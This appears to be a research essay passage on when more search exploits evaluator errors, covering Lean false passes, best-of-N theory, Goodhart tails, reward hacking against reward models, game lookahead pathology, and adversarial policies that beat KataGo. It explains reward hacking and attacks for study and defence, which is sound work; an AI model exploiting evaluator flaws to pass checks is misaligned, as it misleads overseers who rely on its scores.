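Most of the errors in this sample couldn't produce a false pass, and some made the provers look worse than they were. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 defective problems that two provers had failed completely, one prover solved three of them and the other solved two.

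A small share of weak statements can still account for most of the apparent successes on very hard problems. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 open conjectures are accidentally easy in Lean, borrowing the audit's 3% from a different kind of problem. A prover that solves all of these and 1% of the rest will produce about 40 apparent solutions, three-quarters of them false passes. This fits the experience of the *Formal Conjectures* team, who regularly run AlphaProof and similar systems on the whole collection and find that the results mainly reveal wrong statements. Search can therefore find flaws before true solutions, which is measure (a), even when the proof checker is nearly perfect.

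But the number of weak statements is limited, and a better prover doesn't create new ones. If the prover in the example improves until it solves 10% of the real problems, it will produce about 127 apparent solutions, fewer than a quarter of them false. On measure (b), the false share falls as search gets stronger. It falls faster if people repair the statements that the early proofs expose.

The *Formal Conjectures* team has fixed 291 wrong statements so far, most of them errors of translation into Lean. AI systems exposed some of these errors by proving or disproving something they shouldn't have been able to. The team also adds simple test statements to each new definition, because a definition that fails in an easy case is probably wrong in the hard one too. When a prover settles an open conjecture, a person checks that the Lean statement matches the original. *OEIS Open* (2026), another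 collection of unsolved problems, uses conjectures about integer sequences to lower the risk of mistranslation.

It also helps if someone else writes the statement before the search begins. When OpenAI proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, its Lean proof used the statement already in *Formal Conjectures*, with only technical changes.

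Readers still have to check how much of a result the Lean code covers. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, not the conjecture itself. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, with a Lean proof of a single counterexample, which would be enough to refute the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) cites a public build report in which Lean accepted the proof. The papers also make broader claims, including that infinitely many such counterexamples exist.

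Some statements are too long for anyone to check easily. The company Axiom Math has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. Xena considers the fact that Axiom's system proved the statement to be the best evidence that the statement is right. With a theorem this precise, a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false, and then no amount of search would have found a proof.

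## The view that there is a turning point, and how to calculate it

The two views so far disagree less than they seem to, because a larger pool of candidates contains larger scoring errors and is also more likely to contain a true solution. On the third view, the balance between these effects depends on a few properties of the evaluator and of the source of candidates, and anyone who can measure them can work out whether there is a turning point and roughly where it is.

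### Evaluators that only pass or fail

As before, p is the chance that an attempt is a true solution that passes, and q the chance that it is a false pass. A search that stops at its first pass returns a true solution on attempt k if the first k − 1 attempts all fail and the next one is a true pass. Adding this up over N attempts gives the chance of ending with a true solution:

p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)<sup>N</sup>]

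The first factor is the share of passes that are genuine, and it doesn't contain N. The second is the chance that anything passes at all. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves a more general version of the formula and shows that the chance of returning a true solution never falls as N grows. It levels off at p/(p + q), which is the ceiling on resampling that Stroebl and colleagues describe. So on a single task, more blind search doesn't make flaws more likely relative to true solutions. False passes hardly matter while N is small. With q = 0.001, the chance of success after ten attempts is at most one percentage point lower than it would be with a perfect evaluator.

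*Odds Law* (2026) gives the same result in terms of odds. Passing a check multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by the ratio of the check's acceptance rate for correct candidates to its acceptance rate for wrong ones. If a check accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones, it multiplies the odds by nine, which raises a one-in-ten chance of being correct to one in two. Making more attempts doesn't change this ratio. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves the same for single steps of reasoning, provided the check stays the same on every attempt. A developer who loosens the check after repeated failures changes q.

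### Easy and hard tasks together

People usually run a search on many tasks, and the tasks differ. For example, 1,000 tasks might all have q = 0.005, with p = 0.5 on half of them and p = 0.001 on the other half.

| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks that end with a true solution | Tasks that end with a false pass | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 251 | 5 | 2% |
| 10 | 500 | 29 | 6% |
| 100 | 533 | 193 | 27% |
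| 1,000 | 578 | 421 | 42% |

The evaluator's reliability and the genuine share of passes on each task stay constant throughout. But after ten attempts the search has finished nearly all the easy tasks, so almost every later pass comes from a hard task, where only 0.001/0.006, or 17%, of passes are genuine. More search therefore looks steadily worse on measure (b), the false share of accepted candidates.

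The number of true solutions still rises, so the turning point depends on how much harm a false pass does. On the hard tasks, each true solution comes with five false passes. If a false pass does as much harm as a true solution does good, the best budget in this example is seven attempts per task. If false passes do no harm, there is no turning point.

Real tasks can be this uneven. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, has an average success rate of 27% per attempt on one set of 128 maths problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Iyengar puts the real figure at 61%, which is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

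Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured how often false passes occur as a model needs more attempts. They sorted maths problems by how many attempts the model needed before an automatic check passed one of its answers, then had human experts examine a sample of those answers. The experts rejected 28% of the answers to problems that needed two attempts, 35% for three or four attempts, and 49% for five to eight. Many false passes were lucky guesses, with the right final answer but broken reasoning. Two language models judged the same material and also found more false passes on the harder problems, but far fewer overall (24% and 13% in the hardest group).

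The example assumes that q is the same for every task, which is doubtful. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found higher false-positive rates on harder problem sets, which would make late passes even less trustworthy. In Iyengar's data, however, a language model that checks software fixes is more lenient on the easy ones.

### When the highest score wins

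Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer instead of stopping at the first one that passes, so a wrong answer is chosen only if it outscores every correct one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) models this as a contest between the correct answers and the wrong ones. If each answer has probability p of being correct, about np of n answers are correct and the rest are wrong. Best-of-N succeeds if the highest score among the correct answers beats the highest among the wrong ones.

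Going from one answer to two helps if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. With very many answers, only the extreme top of each group matters. If scores in both groups are normally distributed, the averages settle the first question and the spreads settle the second, which gives four patterns:

| Group with the higher average score | Group with the wider spread | Accuracy as n grows |
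|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Rises towards 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Correct | Wrong | Rises, then falls towards zero |
| Wrong | Wrong | Falls towards zero |

If the spreads are equal, selection favours the group with the higher average in the long run. Even in the favourable cases, with normally distributed scores the chance of failure shrinks only about as fast as a power of n, whereas with a perfect selector it shrinks exponentially with n.

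The third row has a turning point. Write μ<sub>c</sub> and σ<sub>c</sub> for the mean and standard deviation of correct answers' scores, and μ<sub>w</sub> and σ<sub>w</sub> for those of wrong answers. The flaws-first argument put the largest of n normal errors near σ√(2 ln n), so the top scores of the two groups are roughly μ<sub>c</sub> + σ<sub>c</sub>√(2 ln n) and μ<sub>w</sub> + σ<sub>w</sub>√(2 ln n). Setting them equal and solving for n gives

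n∗ = exp[(μ<sub>c</sub> − μ<sub>w</sub>)² / 2(σ<sub>w</sub> − σ<sub>c</sub>)²]

The exponential makes the turning point, n∗, extremely sensitive to the difference in spreads. If correct answers score one point higher on average than incorrect ones, n∗ is about 23 when the spreads differ by 0.4, about 260 when they differ by 0.3, and about 270,000 when they differ by 0.2.

### The peak comes earlier

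Yano and colleagues say that n∗ marks roughly where the best wrong answer's score catches up with the best correct answer's, not the exact best number of samples. It agreed well with the peak in their simulations, but it can be far off. For example, suppose half the answers are correct, and their scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3. Then n∗ is 260, but accuracy rises from 50% with one answer to 61% with two, peaks at 71% with about 15, and falls to 64% at 260 and 43% at 10,000. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.2 instead, n∗ is 270,000 but the peak comes at roughly 100 answers, although accuracy is still above 60% at n∗.

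A result from Iyengar explains the early peak. When the highest-scoring answer is selected, its chance of being correct is the share of correct answers among those with about the same score. Drawing more answers raises the selected answer's score. This helps as long as higher-scoring answers are more likely to be correct, and starts to hurt when the selected score is usually above the level at which answers are most likely to be correct. In the first example, that level is a score of about 2.4, which takes only about 15 answers to reach.

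You can also find the turning point without assuming normal scores if you have a set of answers already marked right or wrong. You can sort the answers into bands by score and calculate the share that are correct in each band. The chance that the highest-scoring of N answers comes from a given band is the share of all answers in or below that band, raised to the power N, minus the share below it, raised to the power N. Multiplying each band's chance by its share of correct answers and adding the results gives the accuracy of best-of-N. For example, 70% of answers might be in a low band where 20% are correct, 29% in a middle band where 70% are correct, and 1% in a top band where only 10% are correct. Best-of-N would then be right 34% of the time with one answer, 63% with ten, 32% with a hundred and 10% with a thousand.

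The method is weakest in the top band, because a pilot of a thousand answers puts only ten there. Iyengar used this approach to forecast how often software agents would succeed if the top-scoring attempt were chosen. The forecasts were off by 3.3 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for a simple curve fitted to the pilot results.

### Testing the theory on real scores

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score answers from the *Large Language Monkeys* collection, which has 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Correct answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases. In 71%, the wrong answers' scores also had the wider spread, so the theory predicts an eventual decline.

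But accuracy across all the problems kept rising. With one of the larger reward models, it rose from 33.5% with 32 answers to 39.5% with 8,192. On the problems that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking, it fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. The theory is consistent with both results, because the decline it predicts may begin only at sample sizes that nobody will reach. The published averages for one reward model on school maths questions give an n∗ of about 20. Those for another reward model, with harder questions and a different model answering them, give an n∗ with more than 25 digits. The 71% is therefore a poor guide to how often best-of-N does harm in practice.

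The scores are often not normally distributed either. For a reward model called RAMO, the scores of correct answers passed a standard test of fit to a normal distribution on 47% of problems, and to a skewed distribution with adjustable tails on 81%. Such misfits matter most in the tails, which heavily affect any formula about extreme scores.

The study also turned n∗ into a stopping rule that needs no marked answers. As scores come in, the program fits two overlapping normal curves to them and treats the one with the higher average as the correct answers. It stops once at least 32 answers have been drawn, the lower-average curve is the wider of the two, and the estimated n∗ is no greater than the number of answers drawn. The rule fails if the wrong answers have the higher average and the narrower spread, because it then stops a search that would have recovered. The wrong answers had this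 pattern in only 1.4% of cases.

For the four reward models with full published figures, the rule saved 21% to 32% of the computation at the largest budget and changed overall accuracy by less than one point. On the reward-hacking problems, with the larger reward model mentioned above, it raised accuracy at the largest budget from 4.9% to 8.6%, but stopping at 32 answers would have given 15.7%. A likely reason is that n∗ comes after the peak, so a rule that waits for it stops too late.

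### One correct answer, or a constant share

Dalal and colleagues derive a different limit for beam search. They assume that the evaluator's noise is normal with the same standard deviation σ for every candidate, and that correct candidates are better than wrong ones by Δ. Their limit on the number of candidates is

1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

This is about 3 if Δ equals σ, 8 if Δ is 2σ, and 91 if Δ is 3σ. But Yano and colleagues predict steady improvement when the spreads are equal and correct answers have a higher average.

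The two analyses make different assumptions about what a larger pool contains. Dalal and colleagues derive their limit for the worst case described earlier, in which only one candidate is correct. The top score among the wrong candidates rises by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), and the limit is the pool size at which that score, on average, equals the correct candidate's score. Yano and colleagues assume that the share of correct answers stays constant, so the correct and wrong groups grow together and their top scores rise at about the same rate. The gap between the top scores stays near Δ while their random variation shrinks, so the highest-scoring answer is increasingly likely to be correct.

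The difference is large. With Δ equal to twice σ, the chance that the top-scoring candidate is correct is:

| Candidates | Exactly one correct | Each has a one-in-ten chance of being correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 49% |
| 100 | 32% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 99% |

In the middle column, the chance of success falls from the first wrong candidate added, so the limit of 8 is not a turning point. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) makes the same point about best-of-N. The pool has become harder, but the evaluator is still useful, because its pick from the thousand is correct 12% of the time and a random pick would be correct one time in a thousand.

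For independent samples from a language model, it is better to assume that a constant share of candidates is correct, because each new answer has the same chance of being correct. Assuming a single correct candidate suits a search that has already found the one good option and can only add bad ones. Dalal and colleagues call their limit conservative, partly because beam search keeps several candidates at each step, so a correct one can survive without ranking first. They tested beam widths only up to four, and the better of their two evaluators showed no turning point in that range.

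### When a few errors are enormous

Normal distributions have light tails, so very large values are extremely rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of a large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, so the largest of many errors can be far larger than everything else.

Suppose an evaluator scores candidates exactly, except for one in a thousand, where a glitch adds a huge bonus of random size. True quality has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest-scoring candidate's expected quality is 1.5 with ten candidates and 2.3 with a hundred. It falls to 1.2 with a thousand, because the pool then probably contains a glitch. With ten thousand it is almost exactly zero, because the largest bonus decides the winner and is unrelated to quality.

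Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They model the score as true value plus an independent error, and the search accepts only candidates that score above a threshold. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted candidates returns to that of a candidate picked at random. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the average rises without limit.

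Kwa and colleagues also looked at two real reward models. For one of them, the scores of 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normal, and they found nothing extreme when they searched specifically for high-scoring strings. These results are reassuring for moderate searches, but a sample of 16,000 texts would probably not reveal a glitch that affects one text in a million.

Light tails protect a search only if the evaluator's errors are unrelated to quality. In one counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true quality is normal with a standard deviation of one. The evaluator is exact for unusually good or bad candidates, but for the middling two-thirds it adds unbiased normal noise with a standard deviation of two. A very high score, such as one above five, then almost always belongs to a middling candidate, because a lucky error of that size is thousands of times more common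 than a candidate that good. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors related to quality also explain why optimising against a reward model lowered true quality in earlier experiments.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether over-optimising a measure is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that error and quality are independent. If both are normal and quality varies more than error does, selecting for high scores still raises quality. But by the paper's formula, if the error has twice the standard deviation of quality and a correlation of −0.75 with it, each extra point of score comes with a quarter of a point less quality, so search does harm from the start.

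They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which the worst candidates have the largest errors. Selection then drives quality down to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. So heavier tails aren't necessarily worse when errors depend on quality.

It isn't a safe rule for the scores themselves either. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, recommend picking the top-scoring answer when the tail is light and being more cautious when it is heavy. They use "heavy" in their own sense, to mean that many answers score close to a fixed maximum, and found that heaviness varied widely from prompt to prompt. Yano and colleagues reply that a heavy tail of scores is harmless if it consists mainly of correct answers, but a developer who sees only the scores can't tell whether it does.

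### Shared blind spots and guided search

All these formulas suggest that a less noisy evaluator will support a longer search. Asking several judges should help, but only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar looked at eight language models that judged answers to 500 maths questions. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. Going from one judgement to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. Final accuracy barely changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and, with 64 candidates per question, raised final accuracy by 4.8 points.

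The assumption of blind sampling is harder to correct for, because p and q change as a guided search runs. Suppose five-sixths of the cyclist's passing routes are good, and she builds new routes by varying the ones that passed. Each round, every good route leads to two new passing routes, both good, and every route over the missing bridge leads to three, all false. After four rounds the newest passing routes are about evenly split, and after ten rounds 92% of them are false. The starting values of p and q aren't enough to predict this change, so a pilot run has to measure how fast each kind of route multiplies as well as how often it appears.

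## Does looking further ahead cancel the evaluator's errors or magnify them? Evidence from games

In a two-player game, each extra level of search adds a layer of choices, with the program and its opponent choosing at alternate layers. A scoring error at the bottom can change the program's move only if it passes through all these layers, some of which magnify it while others cancel it.

Programs usually pass scores upward by minimax, which Shannon proposed for chess. A position takes the highest score among the positions it leads to if the program is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is.

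Chess programmers knew from experience that programs played better when their minimax searches went deeper. But between 1979 and 1983, Dana Nau, Don Beal and Judea Pearl analysed artificial games in which searching deeper led to worse moves, an effect known as lookahead pathology. Luštrek, in *Pathology in heuristic search*, describes this as a paradox, because the mathematical models were meant to explain why deeper search works.

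### How an error travels upward

Suppose every position is either won or lost for White, and the evaluator gets each one wrong 10% of the time, independently. White has two possible moves, and both lose. The program will score this position as won if it misjudges either move, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

One level higher, Black is to move. If both of Black's moves lead to positions like this one, the program gets Black's position wrong only by getting both of them wrong, which has a probability of 0.19², or 3.6%. The error rate falls because Black has two good moves and the program needs to evaluate only one of them correctly.

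If only one of Black's moves is good, and the other gives White a choice between a winning move and a losing one, the program gets Black's position wrong about 17% of the time. If White has two moves one level higher, and both lead to such positions, the error rate rises to 32%.

Errors therefore shrink where the side to move has several good moves, and grow where all its moves are bad. Which effect wins depends on how common the two situations are. In the simplest artificial games, every position has two moves and the wins and losses are scattered at random. If the designer sets their proportions so that the side to move is winning 62% of the time at every level, the average error at the top is as follows:

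| Levels of minimax above the scored positions | Chance of misjudging the top position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 6 | 25% |
| 8 | 32% |
| 10 | 39% |

With ten levels, the program would do slightly better if it ignored the evaluator and always assumed that the side to move is winning, an assumption that is wrong 38% of the time.

### A game with no early wins

Pearl invented a game called board splitting that has this random structure. Abramson (2013) describes the rules in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, which dates from the 1980s. Two players start with a square board covered in randomly placed ones and zeros. One player cuts it into vertical strips, keeps one and throws away the rest. The other does the same with horizontal strips. They continue until one square is left. The horizontal player wins if it contains a one, and the vertical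 player wins if it contains a zero.

An obvious evaluator counts the ones on the remaining board. Nau showed that this count is fairly accurate and becomes more accurate as the board shrinks. Deeper searches therefore used better scores, but still chose worse moves on large enough boards. Pearl calculated that an evaluator would have to become more than 50% more accurate with each level to avoid this.

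Few evaluators improve that quickly, so Pearl looked for another reason chess programs were immune. He suggested that real games are full of early endings, whose values are exact. A deeper search finds more of them, and a few exact values can offset the noise in the other values. In board splitting, every game lasts equally long, so a search that stops before the end finds no exact values.

Abramson tested this by changing the evaluator to detect some positions that are already decided. For example, if the board contains a complete row of ones, the horizontal player can always keep the strip containing it and is certain to win. Abramson then played 100 random games at each search depth against an opponent that considered only its immediate moves. The new evaluator removed the pathology in every case where the plain count had produced one.

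The new evaluator also did better in a small game where the plain count wasn't pathological. A player who could see ten levels into a twelve-level game won 66 of 100 games with the plain count and 90 with the new evaluator. Part of that improvement may have come simply from one of the patterns Abramson added, which was a win only for the player searching deeply.

### Why chess programs benefit from depth

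Luštrek offers an explanation that doesn't need early endings. Chess programs score positions on a scale, as Shannon's formula did, rather than just labelling them won or lost. Each move changes the true value by a limited amount, so the positions just after a level one are also nearly level, and a small error can make the wrong side appear to be ahead. Positions further down are more often clearly won or lost. If one side is a rook ahead, an error of half a pawn doesn't change which side appears to be winning. The same noise therefore causes fewer serious mistakes in a deeper search. In Luštrek's model, this was enough to prevent the pathology.

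The pathology came back when Luštrek allowed only a few different scores. Repeatedly taking the highest and lowest scores removes the extreme values, and if there were few values at the start, soon only two remain and the program is back to labelling positions as won or lost. This happens faster if each position has many moves.

Minimax can also reduce the noise itself. Suppose a player has two moves whose true values are one unit apart, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of one. Minimax gives the position the higher of the two scores. If the better move's score is too low, the other move's score may be higher and make up some of the difference. The typical error in the position's score is 0.89, which is smaller than the typical error in either move's score.

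An opponent also limits overestimation bias. Suppose four final positions are equally good and their scores have errors with a standard deviation of σ. If one player makes both choices leading to them, the top score is too high by 1.03σ on average, as in best-of-four sampling. If the program makes one choice and its opponent makes the other, the average error is only 0.10σ, because the opponent's preference for low scores offsets most of the inflation from the program's preference for high ones. The cancellation is less complete when there are more moves to choose from.

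In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) brought these explanations together. They simulated several kinds of game and found that pathology was worst when positions had many moves, nearby positions had unrelated values and the evaluator used few distinct scores. Chess has many moves per position, but nearby positions tend to have similar values because a single move usually leaves most of the board unchanged. Chess programs also use finely graded scores.

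The same study found exceptions in real games. Looking further ahead made decisions worse in some situations in two chess endgames, a modified version of the African board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle (a one-player sliding-tile puzzle). Searching deeper can therefore improve a chess program's decisions on average but worsen them in particular positions.

Searching deeper makes a chess program much stronger on average. Stockfish's *Useful data*, a page of measurements on a leading chess program, reports matches between copies of the program that differed by one level of search depth. The deeper copy was stronger at every step from depth 1 to depth 18. The gain peaked at depth 8, at 191 points on chess's Elo rating scale, which means scoring about 75% against the shallower copy. By depth 18 it had fallen to 52 points, or a score of about 57%. In another test, a copy with eight times as much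 thinking time as its opponent won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5.

These are true dose-response results, because the evaluator stays the same and the outcome of a game is the real goal. They show diminishing returns but no point at which more search makes play worse. However, both players share an evaluator and therefore its blind spots, so the matches are weak evidence of how the program would do against an opponent that deliberately exploited them.

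### A perfect evaluator and a worse decision

Many programs have replaced full minimax with Monte Carlo tree search, which adds one position at a time to a growing tree and spends more effort on moves that have done well so far. At each position it follows the move with the highest value of

average score + c√(ln n / m)

where n is the number of times the search has visited the position and m the number of times it has tried the move. The second term favours neglected moves, and c determines how strongly. On reaching a new position, the program scores it and includes the score in the average of every position on the path. When time runs out, it plays the move with the best average.

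*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) asks whether this method can also get worse with more search. It uses artificial games in which every position is won or lost. A player in a winning position always has at least one winning move, and each of the other moves loses with a fixed probability, called the critical rate. If the rate is zero, every move from a winning position preserves the win, and if it is one, only one move does.

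At a critical rate of one, a search of N positions provably becomes pathological if c is at least √(N³/(2 ln N)), even when the evaluator is perfect. Averaging causes this because, when c is that large, the search spreads its effort evenly over the whole tree instead of concentrating on good moves, and each move's average depends mostly on positions far below it.

Suppose a game has two moves per position, and one of the program's moves wins while the other loses. Immediately after these moves, the evaluator correctly scores the resulting positions as 100% won and 0% won. Two levels further down, half the positions below the winning move are won, compared with a quarter of those below the losing move. Five levels down, the figures are 69% and 66%. With such a small gap, the choice can depend on which positions the search happens to have reached.

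Every individual score is right, so the evaluator isn't at fault. A program with a perfect evaluator should look only one move ahead, though minimax would have preserved the right answer at any depth. A fall in quality with more search therefore doesn't by itself show that the search has exploited flaws in its evaluator, because the way the program combines correct scores can also cause it.

The theorem has little direct practical relevance because it requires c to be about 330 for a search of only 100 positions, whereas programmers usually set c near one. But Nguyen and Ramanujan also ran experiments with much smaller values of c, using imperfect evaluators modelled on Stockfish's scores for real chess positions. They generated 500 games for each combination of settings and increased the search from 10 positions to 100,000. At a critical rate of one, more search eventually made decisions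 worse in every combination. At 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves per position and c was high, and at 0.5 the effect almost disappeared.

Real chess often looks dangerous by this measure. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated that 40% to 50% of the chess positions they sampled had critical rates above 0.9. But they didn't show that Monte Carlo search is pathological in chess. Unlike chess, their artificial games gave searches few of the exact values that cured the pathology in Abramson's experiment, because they made the games 50 levels deep so that searches would rarely reach an end.

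They also found that minimax was pathological in these games at critical rates of 0.7 and above, even though the scores were finely graded, so fine scores alone are not enough to prevent the pathology. They advise plotting decision quality against the amount of search before relying on the method in a new setting.

### Atari players that got worse by looking ahead

Single-player video games have no opponent to offset the program's overestimates. Hallak and colleagues' study of Atari games is one of the clearest cases of search exploiting a flawed evaluator, because only the evaluator was inexact.

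Hallak and colleagues took players that other researchers had already trained to superhuman scores with Rainbow, a reinforcement-learning method. Such a player estimates the total future reward of each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hallak and colleagues added a search without any further training. The search used a copy of the game to simulate every possible sequence of actions up to four steps ahead, so the predicted screens and rewards were exact. It added the rewards along each sequence to the trained player's estimate of the reward after that, and took the first action of the sequence with the highest total.

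This lowered scores in many of the games, sometimes to the level of random play. The drop was largest with a single step of lookahead, and Frostbite's scores fell the most.

The paper illustrates the problem with a moment in Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in the air. The ball is dropping, and the trained player's estimates for the current screen correctly favour moving left. But when the search looks one step ahead and compares the screens that follow, the screen after "left" has the lowest estimate, so the search picks "right". The low estimate is reasonable because the player is about to lose the ball, but the estimates for the other screens are too high. The trained player nearly always went left at such moments, so it had hardly ever seen what happens after the other moves.

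Such mistakes were common. The one-step search chose the same action as the trained player in only 18% of situations in Breakout and 1.96% in Frostbite. Breakout has four actions and Frostbite has 18, so random choices would have matched the trained player's 25% and about 6% of the time. Adding random noise to good decisions would not push agreement below chance, so the low figures suggest that the search systematically favoured actions the trained player had learned to avoid.

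Hallak and colleagues explain this by the difference in noise. They assume that estimates are unbiased everywhere but noisier after unfamiliar actions, with a standard deviation of σ<sub>e</sub> instead of σ<sub>o</sub>. As in the earlier example with ten actions, this gives the noisier group an unfair advantage. For A actions and d steps of lookahead, before discounting, the advantage is roughly

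√(2 ln A) × (σ<sub>e</sub>√d − σ<sub>o</sub>√(d − 1)) − (σ<sub>e</sub> − σ<sub>o</sub>)/2

If unfamiliar estimates are twice as noisy as familiar ones, two steps of lookahead give unfamiliar actions an advantage of 2.5σ<sub>o</sub> with four actions and 3.9σ<sub>o</sub> with 18. This may be why lookahead did the most harm in Frostbite, which has 18 actions. To check the assumption about noise, the study measured how much the estimates changed when the program looked one step further. The average change for other actions was 1.5 times as large as for the trained player's own choices in Breakout, and twice as large in Frostbite.

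The correction subtracts this advantage from every sequence that begins with an action the trained player would not have chosen. The program can estimate the two noise levels from the changes after one step, so the correction needs no new training. With it, scores rose steadily with depth in all the games tested. At four steps they were often more than double the trained player's original score, and in BeamRider they were about five times as high. In Asteroids, plain search did as well as the corrected version. The researchers tuned the strength of the correction, so some of the improvement may depend on having a way to measure the true score.

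It is less clear why one step did more damage than four. Hallak and colleagues point to discounting, which gives the estimates less weight in a deeper search. But with a discount factor of 0.99, a common setting for programs that play Atari games, four steps reduce the weight of the estimates by only 4%. The extra rewards observed in those steps may matter more.

The results are consistent with the earlier argument that replacing guesses with outcomes limits the damage from an evaluator's errors. That limit depends on the evaluator's largest error, which can be enormous in situations that weren't in its training. A trained player that avoids those situations can do much better than the limit guarantees until a search leads it into them.

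Another experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. The researchers trained new players from scratch with the search switched on, so the estimates came from situations that the search visited, and no correction was necessary. After two days of training on the same hardware, the average score in Asteroids was 2,093 with one step of lookahead and 17,929 with four. Four steps beat one in all five games reported, although Video Pinball scores were lower with four steps than with three.

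### An opponent that looks for the flaws

KataGo was the strongest open-source Go program when researchers began attacking it. It combines Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. It learned by playing against itself, and its network rivals top professionals even without search. Its users measure search in visits per move, roughly the number of times the program goes down the search tree before it plays.

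Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program could run KataGo's network on any position but not inspect its inner workings. It learned to get KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then capture the group. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacking program plays Go poorly enough that human amateurs can beat it.

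More search by KataGo made the attack less successful, but only slowly:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The paper also tested a version of KataGo with a rule against ending the game too early. The attacker won all 1,048 games when that version used no search and 95.7% of games when it used 4,096 visits. The win rate clearly declines overall, but the samples at the highest search settings are too small to show exactly how fast.

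So more search does reduce the harm from the flaw in KataGo's evaluator, and there is no sign that the harm grows again at higher visit counts. But KataGo is already much stronger than any human in normal play at 4,096 visits. At ten million, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost most of its games to a program that amateurs can beat. Search can correct the network only when it reaches positions close enough to the capture to reveal it, and the network scores earlier positions as safe.

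Other flaws disappear with very little search. Wang and colleagues had first trained an attacker that tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but only 15% when KataGo used eight visits. A version of the attacker that used more computation to simulate KataGo's search in full, instead of assuming that KataGo played without search, still won 88%.

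Searching harder during the game did not help the ring attack in the same way. The attack worked best with 128 to 600 visits per move, and more visits did not help and may have hurt. The important search had already happened in training, where the attacker tried strategies and kept what won. Training the ring attack took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and training the passing trick took 0.13%.

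KataGo's own training was also a very large search, and it had neither found nor repaired the weakness. As far as Wang and colleagues know, strong players had not exploited it either, despite using the program for years. This fits Turner's argument that the aim of a search matters as well as its intensity. Two copies of KataGo trying to win a normal game are unlikely to reach these positions, whereas an attacker rewarded only for beating KataGo found them with a fraction of the effort. A Go expert on the research team then learned the method from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

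### Defences against the Go attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that a small share of games, initially 0.08%, started from positions where the ring attack was under way. Within months the original attacker rarely won. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and it began winning again with a slightly different version of the same attack.

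Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. For one defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training a new attacker against the latest KataGo. The table shows how the best ring attack did against each version, and includes the earlier results from Wang and colleagues.

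| Version of KataGo | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | Attacker's win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before any defence | 97% | 72% at 10,000,000 visits |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% at 65,536 visits |

Each version of KataGo faced a different attacker with a different amount of training, so the rise in the figures from 2023 to 2024 doesn't necessarily mean that KataGo was becoming easier to beat. But none of the defences stopped an attacker trained specifically against it.

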